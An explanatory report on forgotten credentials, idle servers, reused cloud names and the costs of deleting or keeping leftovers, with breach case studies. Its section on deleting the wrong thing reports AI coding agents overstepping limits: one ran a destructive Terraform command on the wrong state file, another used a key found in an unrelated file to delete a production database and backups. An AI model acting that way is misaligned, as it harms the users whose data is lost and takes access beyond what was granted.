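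GitGuardian can test a secret only if it knows how to try it with the service that issued it, which rules out 46 percent of the leaked secrets it rates as critical. Public code also includes many hobby projects and student exercises, whose keys may open nothing of value. And GitGuardian doesn't know whether the person who created a key has left their employer or still uses the key, so the 64 percent doesn't measure how many keys departed employees left behind. It does show that keys rarely expire or get replaced unless someone acts, even after they become public. The owner of a key that a departed employee left in a private script, where no outsider has seen it, has even less reason to act.

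GitGuardian says old keys stay valid because of the same dilemma that affects scheduled jobs. Developers copy a key into build systems, scripts and server images, and share it with suppliers. Cancelling it may then break programs that nobody has listed, so many teams leave it active. The company did not measure how often this is the reason, but it fits the engineer's case well because the person who could have said where the copies were has left.

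Copies of keys also turn up outside code. In the companies whose internal systems GitGuardian monitors, 28 percent of the leaks it found in 2025 were only in tools such as chat channels and support tickets, where people often paste a key while fixing an urgent fault. Only 4 percent were in both code and these tools, so a search of the leaver's code would miss many of the keys they had shared. GitGuardian also found keys in publicly exposed stores of server images, and some of those keys still worked after the owners had made the stores private.

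### Why OWASP puts offboarding first

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, issued its first list for non-human identities in 2025, with improper offboarding at the top. *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation, lists leaked secrets second, excessive permissions fifth, long-lived secrets seventh, and people's use of non-human identities tenth.

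The first entry in Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10* covers the failure to deactivate service accounts, keys and similar identities that are no longer needed. The guide, from a company that sells protection for such identities, mentions those belonging to abandoned applications, those left behind by departing staff, and those whose managers are no longer responsible for them. The entry therefore applies when a project ends as well as when an employee leaves.

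According to Easy4Hub's *Do We Really Need OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), an anonymous blog post, OWASP ranks risks by how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness, how much damage can follow, how common the weakness is, and how hard it is to detect. Improper offboarding would rate as a serious risk on all four criteria. Someone who finds a working key can sign in with it, and the damage can be severe because service accounts often have extensive permissions. The audits suggest that poor oversight is common, and an orphaned account has no owner who might notice that somebody else is using it.

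Good offboarding also reduces the harm from leaked keys, the second risk on the list. If companies reliably revoked keys at the end of each project, many of the keys in old code would be useless to a thief. This is a reasonable argument for ranking offboarding above leakage.

The ranking reflects specialists' judgement rather than a count of attacks. Its categories overlap, since a forgotten key with no expiry date belongs under both the first entry and the seventh. The USCIS accounts that had five-year-old passwords and let people sign in by hand would fit at least two others. According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10*, OWASP supported the list with several recent incidents, including breaches at Okta in 2023 and at Microsoft and the Internet Archive in 2024. All of them involved non-human identities, but not necessarily failures of offboarding. The Microsoft case comes closest, because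 the intruders used an old test application that still had high-level access to the company's systems.

Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* argues that models designed for human users do not fit non-human identities, the same objection Otsuka and colleagues raise about agents. The USCIS case gives this argument some support, since the agency's review software worked for ordinary staff accounts but could not process a service account. Yet the auditors recommended extending the yearly review to service accounts, by hand if necessary. The human model still has some use here, because a person can judge whether a backup program's account is still needed, just as they can for a colleague's. But this requires a reliable list of accounts and someone to ask about each one, and both are often missing.

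### Do machines outnumber people by 82 or 100 to one?

Articles about non-human identities often begin with a ratio of machine identities to people. The figure of 82 to one comes from CyberArk, a company that sells identity security software, which published it in 2025 based on a survey of security managers. GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* says that machine identities can outnumber human ones by 100 to one, but it shows no count to support this. The word "can" also limits the claim to some companies, so it does not support citing 100 to one as an average.

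Surveys are a poor way to count things that respondents have lost track of. CBP could not identify every privileged account on its own network, and Ylonen and colleagues described large organisations that did not know how many SSH keys they had. A security manager at such an organisation can only estimate its total number of machine identities, perhaps from the systems that can list them.

The answer also depends heavily on what the manager counts. Imagine a company with 3,000 service accounts and 1,000 employees, a ratio of three to one. Its programs also use 12,000 keys and 25,000 digital certificates, which computers present to prove their identity to each other. Counting those as identities raises the ratio to 40 to one. If the company also creates 60,000 temporary identities a day for programs that run for a few minutes each, counting a whole day's worth raises the ratio to 100 to one,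 although only a few hundred of them may exist at any moment.

Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of how many identities have been left behind. The 60,000 temporary identities in this example disappear by themselves, so they raise the ratio without adding to the backlog. A company with only two service accounts per employee could still have orphaned half of them. It would be more useful to know the share of non-human identities with no current owner or no remaining purpose, which neither ratio provides. The finding that 84 of 112 service accounts at USCIS had missed their yearly review is much narrower, but the auditors knew which accounts they were counting and what they had checked.

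## How many servers and cloud resources are forgotten, and what becomes of them?

Servers are easier to count than keys or service accounts, because software can record how much processor time and network traffic each one uses. An administrator can see from these records that a server has done nothing for months, even if nobody remembers what it was for. The best-known studies of such records, now about ten years old, found that roughly a quarter to a third of the servers in companies' own data centres did no work.

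### Servers that do nothing

Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, found that 30 percent of the almost 4,000 physical servers they studied were comatose, meaning they had delivered no information or computing services for at least six months. They left out servers waiting to go into service. Their data covered five sites in 2014 and came from TSO Logic, a company whose software looks for waste in data centres.

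From this they estimated 10 million comatose servers worldwide, or 30 percent of a total of about 35 million. The estimate assumes that servers everywhere resemble those at five sites whose owners had installed software to look for waste, so the worldwide figure is much less certain than the 30 percent found at those sites.

Koomey and Taylor (2017) repeated the study with 2015 data in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*. The new sample had more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey's blog post *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*. At the seven sites new to the study, 23 percent of the physical servers were comatose. Pooling these sites with the 2014 results gave 25 percent, which Koomey and Taylor took as their estimate for companies that had not yet tried to fix the problem.

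The follow-up counted a server as comatose only if it showed no sign of network, user, processor or memory activity. This strict test misses forgotten servers that are still busy, such as one whose only work is a nightly copy of a database that nobody reads any more. It can also count a standby machine as comatose when its owner wants to keep it for emergencies.

The paper divides the six months into 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, but that many intervals add up to only 60 days. If TSO Logic recorded only 60 days, some of the comatose servers may have been inactive for two months instead of six.

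### From 34 percent to 8 percent in a year

Four of the original five sites also supplied data for the second study, and the share of their servers that were comatose fell from 34 percent in 2014 to 8 percent a year later. Koomey and Taylor attribute the fall to the companies' response after TSO Logic's software showed them how many servers were doing nothing. The blog post reports that "an enterprise" cut the share from 30 to 8 percent, but 30 percent was the figure for all five sites.

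Some of the four sites added servers during the year, which would lower the percentage even if nobody removed anything. But the published percentages imply that the sites had roughly 3,000 servers in both years, so growth can explain very little of the fall. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. The fifth site, which had about 1,000 servers, did not permit use of its 2015 data, and it may have made less progress.

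Still, a fall this large suggests that the companies had no good technical reason to keep most of the comatose servers. They had been able to remove these servers all along, and did so within a year of seeing a list.

### Virtual machines were no better

A virtual machine is a server that exists only as software, and several can share one physical computer, called a host. In the 2015 data, about 30 percent of virtual machines were comatose, slightly more than the share of physical servers that were. About 10 percent of hosts were comatose too. A host counted as active if just one of its virtual machines was active, so an active host could still have many comatose ones.

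A company has to buy a physical server, install it and eventually carry it out of the building, while an administrator can create a virtual machine in minutes and delete it with a command. If the labour of removal were the main obstacle to retiring servers, far fewer virtual machines should have been comatose. But before removing either kind, somebody has to find out whether anyone still needs it, and that takes as long for a virtual machine as for a physical server.

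These virtual machines ran on hosts that the companies already owned, so deleting one might not save money immediately. A cloud customer pays for each instance by the minute, so they have a stronger reason to delete it.

### Idle machines in the cloud

*Firm Productivity and Learning in the Digital Economy* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of cloud customers, analysed processor records from over one billion virtual machines that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one global provider between 2017 and 2023. It classed a machine as idle if, for at least 95 percent of a seven-day period, its processor use stayed below 10 percent, which the computer's background tasks can account for. Ignoring the highest 5 percent of readings kept brief spikes from distorting the result.

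On average, firms made productive use of 60 percent of the computing capacity they rented. The other 40 percent combines idle machines with machines that were larger than the work required, so it doesn't measure how much firms had forgotten. An idle machine may also have an owner who plans to use it later.

Most cloud machines don't last long enough to be forgotten. Those that firms created during one week in 2022 lasted two and a half days on average, and the most common lifetime was one day. But a machine that someone forgets for a year runs as long as about 145 average ones combined. Forgotten machines can therefore make up a noticeable part of the bill even when they are a very small share of the machines created.

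Differences between firms also lasted longer for idle machines than for oversized ones. On a scale from 0 (the differences disappear) to 1 (they persist in full), Brand and colleagues measured 0.33 for idle machines and 0.10 for oversized ones after five years. They suggest that firms learn to choose the right size of machine more readily than they learn to keep track of what they are running. The more productive firms were more than twice as likely as the others to notice an idle machine and shut it down. The largest quarter of firms did about 6 percent worse on idleness than the smallest quarter, though they were better at choosing the right size.

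Paying by the minute clearly hasn't solved the problem. These figures can't be compared directly with Koomey and Taylor's, though, which required six months without activity rather than seven days.

### Lower figures that measure something else

Some reported figures for cloud use are much lower. The *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) is based on records from tens of thousands of clusters, which are groups of servers that run programs together. Its publisher, Cast AI, sells software that adjusts cloud capacity automatically. According to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*, processor use was 8 percent, down from 10 percent the year before, and use of graphics processors, the expensive chips that run AI models, was 5 percent.

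An average of 8 percent can be consistent with the 60 percent that Brand and colleagues found. Suppose a server runs at 90 percent of its capacity for two hours a day and is idle the rest of the time. Its average use is 7.5 percent, but Brand and colleagues would count it as fully productive because the firm needs a machine of that size at the peak. Cast AI measured real use, but at companies that were about to switch on its product, and these may be more wasteful than most. A server with low average use also hasn't necessarily been abandoned.

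Some unused cloud capacity isn't rented by any customer. *Coach* (2025), a study of over one million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, distinguishes three kinds of unused capacity: capacity that the provider hasn't sold; capacity that it can't sell because the server has run out of another resource, such as memory; and capacity that customers have rented but don't use. Only the third kind can include resources that customers have forgotten.

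Surveys of cloud spending are weaker evidence than any of these records, because respondents can't reliably count what they have lost track of. Brand and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Flexera as an example of firms' own reports of underuse. CyberArk's survey of machine identities has the same weakness.

Forgotten machines are still difficult to find automatically. Monitoring software usually looks for sudden changes, so a forgotten server, which is quiet and steady, looks healthy. Javed, Yang and Shahid (2026), in *Unsupervised Detection of Long-Term Idle Periods in Large-Scale On-Premises Server Fleets*, instead searched for machines whose activity barely varied from hour to hour. They tested the method on 509 servers and report that it identified underused machines about five times more effectively than a simple rule. The rule was a weak baseline because it required a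 server to be among the steadiest tenth on all five measures at once. The researchers also had no list of which servers people had really stopped using, so they could not check how many flagged machines were safe to remove.

### When the resource is gone but its name survives

Deleting a server can create a different problem, because other systems may still contain its address and somebody else may later receive that address. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) defines a dangling reference as an expired or non-existent package or domain that users or software still refer to. Deleted servers and storage can also leave dangling references.

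The departing engineer's test server, which had a web address pointing to it, shows how this can come about:

1. The engineer rents a web server and names it "billing-test". The cloud provider gives it an address that consists of this name and the provider's own domain.
2. The engineer adds an entry to the company's domain records, so that visitors to test.example.com reach the server.
3. A year after the engineer leaves, an administrator sees the server on the bill and deletes it. The provider makes the name "billing-test" available again.
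4. Nobody deletes the entry in the company's domain records.
5. Another customer of the provider takes the name "billing-test". Visitors to test.example.com now see whatever that customer puts there, under the company's own address.

By shutting down the old server, the administrator saved the company some money but made it possible for a stranger to take the name. Keeping the server running would also have been risky, since comatose machines often lack the latest security updates, as Koomey and Taylor point out. The company needed to shut down the server and remove the entry.

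The same sequence can occur with other kinds of resource, although the next customer gets them in different ways.

| What the first customer gives up | How the next customer gets it | Where references may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Network address (the number that identifies a server) | The provider assigns it from a pool | Domain records, phone apps, other servers |
| Name of a web server or similar service | The customer chooses it | Domain records, program code |
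| Name of a storage space | The customer chooses it | Installers, update programs, web pages |
| Account name on a code-hosting site | The customer registers it | Lists of components in other people's software |

### Five million messages for previous tenants

Eric Pauley, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University measured what arrives at reused network addresses in *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022). Over 101 days from March 2021, they rented more than three million servers in one region of Amazon's cloud. The servers received 1.5 million different addresses, 56 percent of the region's available pool. The team kept each server for ten minutes and listened without requesting or sending any data, according to Penn State's *Cloud server leasing can leave sensitive data up for grabs* (2022).

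The researchers received more than five million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions, locations and personal details. They also found 5,446 domain names that still pointed to addresses their owners had given up, including 23 of the 1,000 most popular domains. Some of the requests they received were for the US health department's website.

Pauley told IT Brew (2022) about a financial services organisation that had set up a cloud server to receive messages about transactions. It later shut the server down, but the messages kept coming. The old address was in the systems that sent the messages, so checking the organisation's domain records would not have revealed it. The researchers' website, *Cloud Squatting*, lists phone apps with a fixed address inside them as another source of the problem. The company that released such an app can publish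 a corrected version, but it can't make every user install it.

Many of the affected customers the researchers interviewed knew little about how their departments used and closed dozens or hundreds of separate cloud accounts. The study did not establish whether criminals were collecting such messages. Pauley and a partly new team have since developed a defence that changes how cloud providers hand out addresses (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025, *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale*).

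### Twenty thousand hijacked names

*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) presented the first evidence that attackers were taking over released cloud resources in practice. Starting in January 2020, the researchers monitored 1.5 million web addresses that led to cloud services, and the list grew to 3.1 million over three years. The addresses belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. The researchers downloaded pages every week and looked for the same suspicious change on unrelated sites, such as the addition of thousands of gambling pages.

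The researchers identified 20,904 hijacks, and more than 300 of the affected organisations confirmed them. The victims included 31 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. A large company may have thousands of web addresses, though, and one hijack is enough to include it. Fewer than 1 percent of the monitored addresses were hijacked.

About 75 percent of the hijacked pages the researchers collected used the victim's good reputation to raise other sites in search rankings. The researchers also found stolen cookies (small files that can keep a user signed in) and fraudulent certificates, which make a false site look genuine to a browser. Many hijacks ended within 15 days, but more than a third lasted over 65 days, and some lasted more than a year.

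Every hijack that Frieß and colleagues found involved a resource whose name the customer could choose freely. They found none on Google's cloud, which assigned random names, and none that used a recycled network address. They concluded that attackers would rather register a name than rely on luck to get an address, and recommended that providers generate names at random.

This does little to make the Penn State result less worrying, because the two studies would detect different things. Frieß and colleagues looked for websites whose content had changed, so they would not have found someone who obtained a recycled address and quietly recorded the incoming messages. The absence of altered websites at recycled addresses is good evidence that attackers rarely use them to put up false websites, but it is weak evidence about how often they eavesdrop.

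### Old software that still asks for updates

The hijacked websites mostly deceived people and search engines. An abandoned storage space can be more dangerous if programs fetch files from it automatically. In late 2024, the security company watchTowr searched for references to abandoned Amazon cloud storage spaces, called buckets, that governments, large companies, technology firms and major software projects seemed to have used. It registered about 150 of the names. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in 2025, reports that the buckets then received more than eight million requests for files in two months.

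The requests were for software updates, ready-to-run programs, server images and templates for setting up cloud systems, among other things. Many came from the networks of government agencies, armed forces, banks and universities. watchTowr sent back nothing harmful, but said an attacker could have sent malicious files. A 2012 security notice on the website of the US cybersecurity agency CISA still linked to one of the abandoned buckets, which had once held a software fix. CISA removed the link, and Amazon took over the buckets so that nobody else could register them.

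Eight million requests could come from far fewer vulnerable computers, because one forgotten update program may ask for the same file every hour. Some requests to abandoned names come from people scanning the internet for weaknesses. In *It's By Design*, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez registered "accountname", an unused Azure storage name that often appears in tutorials. It received about 54,000 requests in four weeks, many of them guesses at the location of passwords and other secrets. But watchTowr recorded a huge number of requests for the exact file that an antivirus program checks for updates, which a scanner is unlikely to guess.

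Even a cloud provider can lose track of references to its own services. Between January and April 2024, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez found that Microsoft's public code, software packages and server images still referred to more than 8,000 Azure resources that no longer existed. In one case, Microsoft removed the reference from its code in January 2019, but a server image built earlier still contained it five years later. In another, Microsoft moved the installer for one of its tools to a new address, but the program that announced new versions kept giving the old one. A second program detected that the old address did not work and stopped the announcement. Microsoft has since taken over the reported resources or removed the references.

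References to abandoned accounts on code-hosting sites seem to be much rarer, at least in popular software. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) examined projects in the programming language Go with more than 1,000 "stars", a measure of popularity on GitHub. These projects download components from other people's accounts, and anyone could have registered 30 of the account names, or 0.66 percent. The researchers registered the names to protect the projects.

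*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) describes two problems that can arise when a social network lets a company use its domain name as its username. If the company gives up the domain, the next buyer may gain control of the company's account and everything in it. But in some systems, the person who first linked the domain keeps access to the account after losing the domain, so a buyer may find a stranger already using the matching account.

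### Cleaning up the references

An administrator who deletes a resource therefore also has to find out what refers to it, preferably before deleting it, while the logs still show who is connecting. The company's own domain records are the easiest place to start. According to *Cloud Squatting*, most cloud providers offer a type of record that disappears along with the service it points to. References in scripts, server images and other departments' systems take longer to find, and removing one from the current code does not remove it from copies people made earlier.

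The owner cannot change some references, such as a link in somebody else's security notice or an address inside an app on a customer's phone. In these cases it is safer to empty the storage bucket but keep its name, so that old software gets an error instead of a stranger's file. This is cheap. watchTowr spent a little over $400 on its 150 buckets, including recording and searching millions of requests. But the company has to keep the empty bucket for years, with a named owner and a note of why it exists, or an administrator may delete it in a later cleanup.

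## Why are leftovers not deleted, and what do they cost?

An administrator who deletes a forgotten server may find that somebody still needed it, for example to run the payroll. But if nobody needs the server and it stays, the company goes on paying for it, and an intruder may get in through it. Many companies keep forgotten servers for years, and this isn't always careless, because under fairly ordinary assumptions keeping a server is cheaper than deleting it.

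### The sum for one server

The decision depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that somebody still needs the server.
- D is the cost of deleting it if somebody does.
- k is what it costs to run each month.
- r is the chance, in any one month, that somebody abuses it.
- H is the harm if they do.
- T is the number of months the company considers.

Deleting the server pays when

pD < (1 − p)(k + rH)T

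The left side is the expected cost of deleting, or the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. The right side is the expected cost of keeping something nobody needs. It includes the factor (1 − p) because a company that needs the server has to pay for it and accept its risks anyway.

The figures in this example are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that somebody needs the server, in which case deleting it would cost $50,000. The expected cost of deleting it is then $1,000. Keeping the server costs $20 a month to run, plus a 0.01 percent monthly chance of abuse that would cost $500,000, which adds an expected $50 a month. Counting these costs only if nobody needs the server, which has a 98 percent chance, gives an expected cost of 0.98 × ($20 + $50), or $68.60 a month. Keeping the server is cheaper over 12 months, at about $823, but deleting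 it is cheaper over 24 months, when keeping it would cost about $1,646.

T should be how long the server would remain if nobody deleted it, which can be a long time. Most of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian retested still worked more than three years after they became public. But a manager who considers only this year's budget will set T to 12 months, keep the server, and do the same next year. After five such decisions, the company has accepted an expected loss of about $4,100 to avoid a risk worth $1,000.

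If the administrator first switches the server off and keeps it recoverable, a mistake costs perhaps $2,000, because whoever needs the server complains and the administrator turns it back on. The expected cost of acting falls to $40, and the savings from deletion exceed that within a month. Over a year, the savings would exceed the expected cost even if the chance that somebody needed the server were almost 30 percent. This works only if the person who needs the server notices in time, and a job that runs once a year may not be missed for months.

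| Assumptions | Expected cost of deleting | Expected saving per month | Deletion pays after |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1,000 | $68.60 | About 15 months |
| Recoverable, so D is $2,000 | $40 | $68.60 | About 18 days |
| A key, which costs nothing to keep | $1,000 | $49.00 | About 20 months |
| Abuse ten times as likely | $1,000 | $509.60 | About 2 months |
| Abuse a tenth as likely | $1,000 | $24.50 | About 41 months |
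| A 10 percent chance that somebody needs it | $5,000 | $63.00 | About 79 months |

Small changes in p matter a lot, so finding out whether anyone uses the server is often worthwhile. A certain answer would let the company avoid both mistakes, which would be worth up to $823 over one year, or about ten hours of an administrator's time at $80 an hour.

The formula leaves out one danger of deletion, which is that a stranger may take over the server's old name.

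### Who pays for which mistake

The sum treats the company as if one person bore all the consequences. In practice, the administrator who deletes a resource has to answer for any outage that results, while another department pays the running costs and the whole company suffers from a break-in. The administrator therefore takes a real risk by deleting a resource and almost none by keeping it, however many months go by.

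If an administrator deletes 100 servers like the one in the example, there is an 87 percent chance that somebody needed at least one, assuming the need for each server is independent of the others. If the administrator leaves them alone, there is a 79 percent chance that nobody abuses any of them in the next two years. Deleting them would still leave the company about $65,000 better off on average over that time. The administrator would receive none of that money and would very probably get an angry phone call from someone who needed a deleted server.

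Interviews with administrators suggest that this worry is real. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to files or buildings at two universities and three non-profit organisations for *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009). They feared being blamed when something went wrong, because they were responsible for the permissions. Most kept records of who had asked for each change, usually the emails themselves. One network administrator tried to disable accounts as soon as he heard that their owners had left, but got complaints from departments that already had a new person using the old account.

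The interviews also help explain why p is hard to estimate. The people who could see and change permissions often didn't know who should have access, and those who did know usually couldn't see the current permissions. Six of the 13 interviewees described staff changes that nobody had told them about. The owner named on a file had often left the university, so one administrator had to email an assistant to ask who had taken over.

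Sending out lists for review did not fully solve this. Every month, one administrator sent the people responsible a list of who had access, but two recipients checked the lists only once or twice a year. When they did, they sometimes found people who should not have had access.

Someone who does open the list has much the same incentives as the administrator. If they remove a permission that a colleague needs, the colleague will complain that day, but if they approve everything, probably nothing will happen. Bauer and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers approve a list without reading it. An organisation's records of completed reviews would not show this either, because they don't distinguish careless approvals from careful ones.

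Bauer and colleagues did not interview anyone at a for-profit company. *Access Control In and For the Real World* (Sinclair, 2013) fills that gap with two studies involving 52 people at four companies in finance, software and health care. It describes current practice as "dysfunctional at best".

Wide access can still be the right choice when a mistaken removal would be disastrous. In *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, Sinclair and Smith describe medical institutions that let every clinician see any patient's records, because a patient could die if a doctor were shut out at the wrong moment. Someone in the power industry also told them that anybody in the control room could do anything, since there might be no time to sign in during an emergency. In both places D is so large that even a careful manager would accept a lot of unnecessary access.

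A contact in financial services told Sinclair and Smith that the need to grant access quickly had led to shared passwords, and that nobody there knew who had access to what, or why. These accounts are anecdotes, and the people who gave them are unnamed, partly because admitting that a security rule was broken can get someone into trouble.

A bad outage can lead a company to stop removing old credentials. Microsoft used to replace the signing keys for its consumer accounts by hand. These keys sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so anyone who steals a key can forge passes. Microsoft stopped replacing the keys in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*, an article on a US government review panel's findings. Hackers later obtained a key that Microsoft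 had issued in 2016 and used it to get into email accounts, including government ones.

Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021. According to a passage of the panel's report quoted by the security company Duo, the delay was due to unforeseen difficulties in strengthening the consumer key system, so fear of another outage may explain only part of it.

### Former employees who came back

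Criminal cases give the clearest evidence of the harm a leftover can do, because a court has established who did what. An engineer resigned from Cisco, a maker of network equipment, in about April 2018. In September he got into the cloud servers Cisco rented from Amazon and ran a program that deleted 456 virtual machines. The machines ran WebEx Teams, Cisco's video meeting and messaging service, and deleting them shut down more than 16,000 user accounts for up to two weeks.

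After a former engineer damaged its network, Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*. The engineer admitted he had acted recklessly, and no customer data was exposed. ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that he used his Amazon cloud key, which evidently still worked five months after he left.

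In a similar case in Singapore, the IT company NCS dismissed a worker for poor performance in October 2022. His last day was in mid-November. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, he used administrator login details to access the company's test system six times in January 2023, once in February and 13 times in March, when he ran a script that deleted all 180 of its virtual servers. NCS discovered the break-in the next day. A court sentenced him to two years and eight months in prison. Cybersecurity Asia reports that the company lost S$917,832 and says "human oversight" let him back in.

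He first logged back in more than six weeks after his last day. A 30-day inactivity timer like the one at USCIS might have locked him out by then. But if his former team of 20 shared the administrator login, their use would have kept it active, and NCS would have had to change the password when he left to keep him out.

These two cases also give a rough idea of D, the cost of deleting something that people need. Cisco lost about $5,300 per deleted machine, and NCS about S$5,100. With a D of $5,000, deleting the server in the example would pay off within two months. These averages could mislead, though, since a company may have hundreds of servers that hardly matter and one whose deletion would stop everything.

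### Old accounts that strangers found

Outsiders have done more damage through leftovers than these two former employees. In May 2021 criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline, whose pipes carry nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They encrypted its office computers and demanded a ransom. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, chief executive Blount (2021) told the Senate that the company believed the criminals had got in through an old profile for its virtual private network, which lets staff connect from outside. The profile "was not intended to be in use". It required only a password, with no second check such as a code sent to a phone, though Blount insisted that the password was complicated, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

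Employees shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline to keep the malware from reaching the control systems, and the company began restarting the lines five days later. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the Justice Department had recovered by June (Fortune, 2021). The ransom was probably a small part of the total harm, because panic buying and fuel shortages affected people across the region. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate H and keep more leftovers than is good for everyone else.

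In late November 2023, Russian state hackers got into an old test account at Microsoft by trying a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts. By the time Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, the hackers had read the emails of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, apparently to find out what Microsoft knew about their group (Microsoft, 2024).

Microsoft (2024) explained in a more detailed statement that the hackers used the test account to find and take over an old test application that still had extensive access to the company's main systems. They then created new applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to email. Someone assessing the test account alone would have put H far too low, because the danger came from what the account could reach.

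Neither Colonial's old profile nor Microsoft's test account required a second check at sign-in. Microsoft said its current rules would require one if the same team set up the test system today. New security rules often apply only to new accounts, so an old account can become easier to attack than newer ones. Treating r as constant in the formula therefore understates the risk from old leftovers. After the attack, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes".

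Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, made a different kind of error. In October 2023, hackers stole some of its credentials by breaking into Okta, which supplies sign-in software. Cloudflare tried to replace all the stolen credentials but missed four out of thousands. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain that staff skipped these four because they wrongly believed nobody used them.

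The staff's belief that the four credentials were unused was a reason to cancel them at once, because cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing and a thief can use it as easily as one in regular use. The four were still in use, so they were not really leftovers, but staff who keep credentials because they seem unused would keep real leftovers too.

The intruder used the credentials to read Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and copied 76 code repositories. The intruder reached no customer data, but Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and replaced equipment in a data centre in Brazil where investigators had found nothing wrong. The work was the company's top priority for more than a month, and most of the effort went into ruling out damage that had not happened.

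### Deleting the wrong thing

Ten months before the intruder was discovered, invalid credentials had caused an outage at Cloudflare. Customers had asked to see when each service token, a credential for programs, was last used, so that they could safely remove unused ones. On 24 January 2023 the company released this feature with a fault that erased the secret part of some tokens. Cloudflare (2023) reports that the fault affected only four accounts, all its own, but two of them supported many of its products. Several services were unavailable for 121 minutes, until engineers restored the tokens from a backup.

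More recently, AI agents have deleted things that people needed. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, lost a live database in February 2026 while an agent was cleaning up leftovers. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, is detailed enough to show where the cleanup went wrong.

He was moving a new website to Amazon's cloud with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written plan and keeps a list, called the state file, of what exists. The same Terraform setup already managed his course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but sharing one network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The accident then took five steps:

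1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated everything as missing and began to create it all again.
2. He noticed and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed. He asked the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those.
3. While the agent was deleting duplicates one by one, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets.
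4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, as this would be cleaner. The command deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not stop it.

The command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including more than 1.9 million rows of answers in one table. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10 percent more for his cloud services because he upgraded his support contract to get help quickly.

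Grigorev had correctly asked for only the duplicates to be removed. The command also worked as designed, but it used the wrong list. Telling the agent to be careful would not have been enough, because Grigorev and the agent had different beliefs about what the list contained, and neither matched Terraform's record. He told Fortune that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes and add safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands and runs every deletion himself.

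PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was working on a test version of that software when a credential failed. The agent had not set out to clean anything up, but according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting some cloud storage. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to send the command, which deleted the live customer database and the backups in nine seconds.

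PocketOS founder Jer Crane said that customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some could not find records for people who had come to collect a car. He also said that Railway, the cloud provider, had allowed the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway later said it had restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage.

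When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed and had not understood the command. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but inaccurate apology. The key is more informative, because an agent that searches files for a way past an obstacle may find credentials that people have forgotten. Leftover keys can therefore make mistaken deletions more likely. Live Science does not report whether anyone at PocketOS still used this key.

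Both owners got their data back because the cloud provider had kept copies beyond the customer's reach. Without those copies, the older coursework would have been permanently lost. The monthly saving that had persuaded Grigorev to share one setup was tiny compared with that loss. A company takes the same risk when it deletes an old database to save $20 a month without checking that it can restore the data.

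### Why nobody knows how often leftovers cause harm

All these cases became public because something went badly wrong. Most leftovers never cause any reported harm, and a mistaken deletion that an administrator quickly reverses doesn't lead to a court case. The cases show that losses in the millions can happen, but not how likely they are.

Bauer and colleagues cite an older study of 49 attacks by insiders, in which 59 percent of the attackers were former employees and 43 percent still had authorised access at the time. Current employees could account for nearly all of the 43 percent, since the other 41 percent of attackers presumably still worked there and current staff normally have access. The 43 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many attackers used access that their employer had forgotten to remove.

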